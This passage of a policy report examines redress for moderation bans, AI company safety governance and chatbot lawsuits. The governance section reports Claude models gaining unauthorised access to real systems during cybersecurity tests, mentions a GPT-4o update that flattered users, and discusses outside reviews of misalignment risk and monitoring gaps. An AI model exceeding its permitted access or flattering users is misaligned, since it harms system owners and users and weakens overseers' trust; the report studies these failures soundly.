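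Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays most of the cost, and the user pays nothing or a small fee. The platform has to engage with the process in good faith, but the decision does not bind it, and either side can still go to court. Because users choose the body and platforms pay it, a body that wants more cases has some reason to favour users. The regulator's power to withdraw certification is meant to limit this bias.

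It is unclear how far these rights apply to someone banned from ChatGPT, which the European Commission has designated as a search engine. But a chatbot ban, like most platform moderation decisions, usually enforces the company's own rules. The Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the companies' own terms, not the law.

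Most corrections come from internal complaints, which led platforms to reverse almost 50 million decisions in two years. Outside bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Many platforms still handle internal complaints badly. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports that its investigations in 2025 focused on poor systems for reporting content, giving reasons and handling complaints.

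### Winning by default

The fullest recent figures are in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre is a certified body that reviews decisions by six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 eligible and decided more than 10,200. Each decision took 65 days on average.

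In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, the platform did not supply the disputed content. In such cases the centre usually rules for the user without judging who was right. Counting these default decisions as wins would put users' success rate at 88%. In the 2,907 cases where the centre could examine the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned |
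|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove reported content | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Account suspensions are the closest match to chatbot bans, but they have the weakest record. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the centre could examine the evidence in fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post that led to the ban, or they send only the user's profile text.

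Platforms may have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing data. In 2025 YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content. Privacy would be a larger problem for chatbots, because a reviewer might need to read months of private conversation rather than the one public post a social media reviewer needs.

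Tech Policy Press reports that the centre began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The centre has since criticised Meta publicly, which suggests that the grant has not made it reluctant to do so.

### Whether platforms obey

A user who wins an appeal on the evidence may still get no remedy. Appeals Centre Europe does not receive consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions. It has issued more than 1,000 decisions on content reported by three groups that campaign against hate speech, and it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

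User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, provides better compliance figures. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of its cases. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok, 53% involving LinkedIn and below 7% involving Meta.

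Some of those authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in presenting the system as useful. Their figures still show that a non-binding decision can work at one company and fail at another. The law is the same for both, so the difference must come from the companies or from the kinds of cases they face.

Much of the benefit of an outside complaint comes before any ruling, because User Rights passes the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. Platforms did this in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. An outside complaint can therefore prompt a platform to reconsider a case even when the reviewer cannot enforce its view.

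### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board began work in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for Meta's decisions about posts. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* explains that the board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

The board decides very few of the appeals it receives. According to its first annual report, it had received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions by the end of 2021, or about one decision for every 50,000 appeals. Fourteen of those decisions overturned Meta's original decision. The board selects difficult or important cases, so the share it overturns is not an estimate of how often Meta is wrong.

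The Oversight Board's main influence is on Meta's rules. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% of them were complete, in progress or, by Meta's account, "work it already does". That last category inflates the figure, because a recommendation changes nothing if Meta was already doing what the board asked. The percentage also counts a small wording change the same as a new appeal right.

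Meta began labelling content that AI had created or altered. It also gave users more specific notices when it removed their content after a government reported that the content broke local law. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), which is Meta's own account, reports that notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Such changes can help many people who never appealed, whereas a successful appeal to a dispute body normally helps only the person who made it.

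The Oversight Board first reviewed a permanent account ban in 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. Meta reviewed the threats properly only after the journalist complained through employees she knew. One of Meta's public pages said that users would be blocked from posting for 30 days after five strikes, while another said ten. On Instagram, Meta had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and permanently closing an account.

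More than 750 public comments met the board's conditions for submission, many of them from people who said they had lost accounts without an explanation or a working appeal. The board could not take up their cases because its charter does not let it accept users' appeals against bans. It could review this ban only because Meta referred it. Because the case was a pilot, the board issued principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. The principles include letting users give written reasons for an appeal and prioritizing human review in borderline cases.

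### Automated bans with automated appeals

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI more to judge which accounts broke its rules and to handle appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including some who had done this work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

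Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but Meta acted only when a newspaper intervened. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* describes a woman who lost 20 years of photographs and contacts and could reach only chatbots. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

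Journalists choose striking cases, and a petition does not show how many bans were wrong. Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

Users could be worse off even if Meta's figures are right, because the figures cover only first decisions, not appeals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human staff wrongly ban 1,000 people and human reviewers later restore 300, leaving 700 banned. An AI system that makes 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly ban 870. If automated appeals restored only 100 of those, 770 people would stay banned. The automated appeals would have to restore 170 to match the old result.

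Hanson lives in the EU, so if no employee took part in refusing her appeal, Meta would seem to have broken Article 20.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's commitments on reporting and complaints binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), and people who appeal will get a text box and space to attach up to three files.

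Despite its size, Meta had not offered a text box before. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box will be enough to overturn a wrongful ban. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026 and wants to know who will read the new evidence, what part automation will play and how quickly Meta must restore accounts. The Commission said that accepting Meta's promises did not mean it had found the company's reporting system fully compliant. The Commission has no other open case about how Meta handles moderation complaints.

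### Who appeals

None of these reversal rates shows how often platforms make mistakes because, as with Anthropic's bans, innocent users probably appeal more often than guilty ones. If they are *k* times as likely to appeal, and reviewers judge every case correctly, then

odds that an appealed decision is wrong = *k* × odds that any decision is wrong.

The centre overturned 52% of the content removals it could examine. That figure fits very different overall error rates, depending on *k*.

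| How much likelier innocent users are to appeal (*k*) | Share of all decisions that would be wrong |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 52% |
| 10 times | About 10% |
| 100 times | About 1% |

Nobody has measured *k* for these platforms, and it probably changes with how easy the appeal route is to find. Courthouse News reports that most of the centre's early cases came from Facebook and Instagram, partly because Meta made the route easier to find. Pinterest produced only eight eligible disputes in about seven months, which could reflect few users, good decisions or an appeal route that was hard to find.

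Three organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes about reported content that the centre examined. They probably picked clear violations, so the 63% overturn rate in that category is a poor guide to how platforms treat the average report.

HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, was open about selecting the cases it used to test the system. Its lawyers chose 301 posts that were very probably illegal, filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four outside bodies. This is a reasonable way to find faults in a procedure, and HateAid accordingly reports patterns and structural defects rather than error rates.

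Whether users get help can also depend on their expertise. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes a Slovak group's finding that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content reported through special channels for expert organisations. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content reported by ordinary users. TikTok took about half an hour but left nearly 80% of such content online.

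Admission rules exclude still more people. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of those rejections because the dispute fell outside Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. People who submitted comments to the Oversight Board complained of wrongful bans in these categories, so some of the people facing the most damaging accusations cannot use the centre. A chatbot appeals scheme that excluded the most serious accusations for safety reasons would have the same gap.

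### Audits that few employers published

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use certain automated tools to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio. It relies on publicity and on other laws against discrimination to make employers respond.

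For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it.

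*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by New York's state comptroller, reports that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of how candidates felt, because most would not know that software had screened them, and those who did might not have reached the right office.

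The law's weakness is relevant to chatbots because it comes from letting the regulated companies apply the definition themselves. A rule requiring developers to publish their rate of wrongful bans could fail in the same way if each developer decided what counted as a ban. The audits themselves are less comparable. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from hiring records without knowing who deserved the job, but calculating a rate of wrongful bans requires someone to establish which users were innocent.

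Larger audits under the Digital Services Act are published more often, but not always. KPMG found that Temu and the pornography site XNXX.com, which both came under the rules for very large platforms in 2024, had not published an audit report by December 2025. The law allows some time between an audit and its publication, so this does not prove a breach.

### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments keep public registers that list the algorithms their agencies use and the purpose of each. These registers have the same problem that weakened the New York law, because a missing entry may mean either that an agency uses no algorithms or that it hasn't reported them.

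The Netherlands Court of Audit avoided this problem by asking the agencies directly (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public register. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 on the public website by January 2025 (*Use of AI in Government*, 2025).

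In both countries, as in New York, someone with the power to demand answers found the public record far from complete. A complete register could tell someone refused a benefit that an algorithm may have been involved, but they would need a separate right of appeal to have the decision changed.

### How the designs compare

| | Who may complain | Who reviews | Does the result bind? | Do errors change the system? |
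|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 complaint | Affected users and people who reported content | The platform | It must reverse unjustified decisions | At the platform's discretion |
| Article 21 dispute | The same people, within each body's scope | A certified outside body | No | Rarely visible from outside |
| Oversight Board | Users appealing about posts, but not bans | A board that picks a few cases | Yes for the post, no for recommendations | Often, through recommendations |
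| Local Law 144 | Candidates, to the city | An auditor, with the city enforcing | The city can fine employers that lack an audit | The law does not require it |

No design does well on all four points. Internal complaint systems correct by far the most decisions, but the company is judging itself. The Oversight Board has the clearest record of changing rules but almost no capacity for individual cases. Outside dispute bodies take thousands of ordinary complaints, but they mainly check whether the platform followed its own policies, so a user who objects that the policy itself is unfair may lose even if the reviewer is sympathetic.

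Individual complaints can still expose a fault in the system if someone analyses them together. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use patterns in the decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated tools and retrain their staff. The law also lists following outside decisions among the ways the largest platforms can reduce the risks they create. There is little public evidence yet that platforms use decisions this way. Tar (2026) reports in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* that the Commission is studying how the bodies work, including how platforms share data with them.

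The most useful lesson for chatbots comes from cases where a company withholds its evidence. Under Article 21, the user formally wins such a case but usually stays banned. A stricter rule would make the company restore the account unless it handed over its evidence within, say, 30 days. That would give the company a strong reason to cooperate, but a missing file could then return an account to someone who had sought help with a weapon. The rule could reduce that risk by letting a security-cleared reviewer see the most sensitive cases, or by restoring access with tighter safeguards while the review continued.

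## Company safety governance: case reports

Outside reviewers of social media bans often could not get the evidence they needed. AI developers hold even more of the evidence about their own models, so most checks on their safety decisions operate inside the company or on terms the company sets. Several of these checks were tested in practice in 2025 and 2026.

### Who can overrule whom

A developer's board can replace the chief executive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect some of the board's members. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a launch over safety concerns. Below the board, staff such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer review test results. They use the company's safety framework, which lists the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses certain thresholds. Employees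 can report breaches through whistleblower lines, and outside reviewers examine some of the company's claims.

A board's formal powers can be weaker than they look. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Altman's allies have since filled the board and that the independent inquiry into the allegations against him produced no written report.

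Companies can also fail to deliver resources they promised. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI. According to the *New Yorker*, the team got 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. An outside body could have caught the shortfall early only if it had been able to inspect how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

### What METR could see and the public could not

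METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

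Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. If a model were pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing, however, the company considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on ruling out that kind of misalignment.

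In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

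The reason for agreeing on a low risk rating matters because capabilities grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of trying if it is able, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If a later model is 80% likely to be capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 4%. A company whose low rating depended on the model's limited capability would then need much better evidence about whether the model would try and whether the safeguards would stop it.

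Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which was redacted for the public. Examples in the redacted material led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version could not have known that they were too optimistic about the monitoring.

This was a fairly light review. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. After the company commented, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but they changed none of their conclusions.

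Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news report, six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company could redact confidential information but could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

Giving evaluators wider access did not make much more evidence public. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew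 that important evidence was missing.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how redaction hid the uncertainty around an Anthropic estimate. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version was consistent with this, at just below two. But the company also considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

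METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the company's own rules may already have come into play.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) had also accepted a conclusion while criticising the evidence for it. The conclusion was Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because later tests, including METR's own, showed that the model could not do the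 work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

| METR's review | Material it saw | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The February report and additional non-public material | Risk very low, but the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal August report only | Risk probably low, but the report far from adequate |
| November 2026, automated research | The private August report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but a warning threshold possibly crossed |

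A sceptic could conclude from the table that the reviewer is friendly to the company and always agrees with it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company, but this requirement does not cover friendships.

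Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the point Gyges stresses, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR can question Anthropic and judge it in public, which meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Any consequences for Anthropic depend on what customers, employees or governments do with METR's findings.

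In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, proposes as a partial remedy that reviewers publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions and check whether the reviewer did a competent job, which would make overly friendly reviewers easier to spot. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" companies' claims is the right goal yet, because most of the claims are too vague to be proved wrong and the science of measuring these risks is young. The November assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard of transparency, and this was Anthropic's choice.

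The best evidence that outside review can improve safety work is a mistake Anthropic found while preparing to share records with METR. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

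Outside review is also spreading beyond one company. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Reviewers who see several companies can notice when one is less careful than its rivals.

### A promise to pause, and a pause without one

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The third version dropped that commitment in February 2026.

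*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, about the change. Calvin listed the change among several signs that the company's conduct did not match its warnings. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker and had no binding rules for models used only inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

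Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, because rivals have less reason to copy a company that has fallen behind. He points to measures that have cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards and support for California's SB 53. If Anthropic stopped development while its rivals continued, this might mostly change who builds the most powerful model.

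But a promise to stop is most useful when it is hard to keep. If a company can delete the promise when competition intensifies, outsiders learn little from it. The old wording also let them check whether the company had provided the assurance and, if not, whether it had stopped. Amodei's examples show a willingness to make sacrifices, but outsiders cannot tell from them when the company will do so next.

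Critics took up the issue again on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organisers cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what a safe company would do. Their signatures show dissatisfaction with Anthropic but are not a test of its models.

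Twelve days later, Anthropic announced a pause that no published rule had required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

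The delay is evidence that Anthropic would sometimes slow down without a binding promise. It is weaker evidence of a large gain in safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The extra weeks could still improve safety more than that estimate suggests if staff use them to fix serious weaknesses. An outside reviewer could check in January whether they did.

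The timing does not show that the statement caused the delay, since a decision this large could easily have taken longer than twelve days. Cotra notes that by September Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing some of their training in response to incidents with their models. In all these cases the company decided when to slow down and will decide when it has done enough.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

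On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. DW reports that the victims were her mother and stepbrother, five children at a local secondary school and a teacher. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its abuse-detection systems had flagged it for "furtherance of violent activities", as Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it.

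OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if an account indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", in the wording given by Seek Your Sounds, and the company judged that this one did not. It said it tried not to refer people too readily because an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

That concern is reasonable. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 accounts banned for violent content belonged to a future attacker, reporting every one would send the police to 9,999 other people for each attacker. But a rule that requires *imminent* danger will miss someone who is months away from acting, however alarming the conversations are. The detector and the staff both identified this account. The company then had to choose between a ban, which does nothing to protect anyone offline, and a police report, which the case did not qualify for.

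CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she also got around the company's systems for keeping banned users out. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had published her name. If OpenAI had recognised her when she returned, a procedure for dangerous users could have made evading the ban a reason to review the original decision.

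The company's conduct after the attack suggests that it was also unprepared to contact the police. The provincial government says OpenAI did not mention the account to its officials at a prearranged meeting the day after the shooting. A day later, the company asked them for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI says it contacted the police proactively, but the force has confirmed only that the company got in touch "after the incident", according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

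On 26 February OpenAI announced "immediate steps", and in April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. A national threshold would move the decision about acceptable risk from a company's staff to lawmakers, who could also require companies to record why they chose not to report a user. OpenAI's published policy still requires the danger to be imminent and credible. If OpenAI interpreted those words differently, the practical effect could be large, but outsiders could not see the change in the policy's text.

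Nobody can know whether calling the police in June would have prevented the attack eight months later, since they might have found no grounds to act. The case is also publicly known because it ended in murder, while the accounts that OpenAI declined to report and that led to nothing are not. It shows that a company can detect a danger and still lack a suitable way to respond, but not where the threshold for reporting should be. Determining that would require following up a sample of flagged accounts, both referred and unreferred.

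### When the author of the safety reports resigns

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. Transparency audits use such reports, among other documents, to judge a company. In October 2026 he resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he called for the rigour of a nuclear power station.

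He mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that involved OpenAI's systems. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

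Trial and error works well when mistakes are small and reversible. OpenAI learned this way that its GPT-4o update flattered users, and it could withdraw the update. Robinson's argument is strongest where a single failure would do irreversible harm. Judging how close current models are to that point requires evidence about the models, and a resignation essay by itself provides little.

Even so, his testimony deserves more weight than an ordinary critic's because he knew what went into the reports and gave up his job to speak. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Similar criticisms from two senior people more than two years apart suggest a lasting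 disagreement about priorities. They do not show how many colleagues agree, because satisfied employees seldom explain publicly why they stay.

A whistleblower channel would have been a poor fit for Robinson's complaint. OpenAI's anonymous hotline and the protections in SB 53 suit an employee who knows that someone falsified a test result or switched off a required safeguard. An investigator can establish whether that happened. A complaint that everyone followed the rules but worked too fast is much harder to investigate, and a manager could truthfully answer that the company had broken no rule.

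An employee with a broader worry can take it to the board or a safety committee, which has the authority to change the schedule but may not use it. For this route to be useful, the committee would need to hear from staff without their managers present, answer in writing and have the power to delay a launch. Otherwise, the employee can only stay quiet, leave or talk to outsiders.

Employees take a risk when they talk to outsiders. Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that there was no reported connection with his resignation, and the dismissals may have been justified. But an employee who cannot tell protected reporting from leaking may say nothing. Clear written examples of what staff may disclose, and to whom, would reduce that uncertainty without requiring a company to tolerate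 every leak.

### Openness about faults and public confidence

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was unusually frank about its failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the unauthorised access to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that the company had not noticed earlier.

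Some informed readers thought better of the company as a result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the August report a moderately positive update, meaning that it slightly improved his opinion. But he is one expert reader of a very long document, and most people heard about the incidents from the news, if at all.

No survey seems to have measured public confidence just before and after one of these disclosures. The closest evidence is Quinnipiac's September poll, in which Americans' expectations of harm from AI had barely changed since March despite the reports about rogue agents. The poll did not separate people who had heard a company admit a fault from those who had learned of it another way.

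This distinction matters because a disclosure gives people bad news and evidence of honesty at the same time. If confidence falls, people may be reacting sensibly to the incident while still giving the company some credit for reporting it. Reactions to the Tumbler Ridge case are hard to separate in the same way. Eby may have been angry about OpenAI's silence at the February meeting, its decision the previous June, or the deaths themselves, and an earlier admission might have changed only the first.

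An experiment could separate the effects by telling some participants that a company had reported an incident itself, others that a journalist had exposed the same incident, and the rest nothing. It should also vary whether the company had fixed the fault. If participants trusted the self-reporting company just as much when it had not fixed the fault, its openness would have led them to forgive it without good reason.

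## Courts and regulators as routes to redress: case reports

A person harmed by an AI company's chatbot can sue or ask a regulator to step in. Boards, safety committees and invited evaluators can criticise the company, but they cannot compensate that person. The cases so far range from a refund of a few hundred dollars to lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers.

### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying their ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from that answer, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, so Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer.

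In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason for customers to check one page of the site against another.

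Fifteen months after Moffatt booked the flights, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It did not order any change to the chatbot. A year before the ruling, an employee responding to Moffatt's complaint had admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the loss was easy to calculate. The airline relied on contract terms that it never produced, and gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers counted both omissions against the airline. Moffatt got an order that a court could enforce, whereas social media users who win at outside dispute bodies because a platform withholds its evidence often stay banned.

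### False stories about real people

A chatbot can also harm someone who never used it. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist an invented account of a lawsuit in which Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025, after about two years. The journalist soon realised that the story was false and never published it, so Walters could not show any damage. The judge also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and found no evidence of negligence.

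OpenAI's warnings helped its defence, but having the right information on another page did not help Air Canada. One reason is that passengers can reasonably expect an airline's website to be right about its own fares. Another is that Moffatt acted on the false answer he received, while the journalist in the OpenAI case did not.

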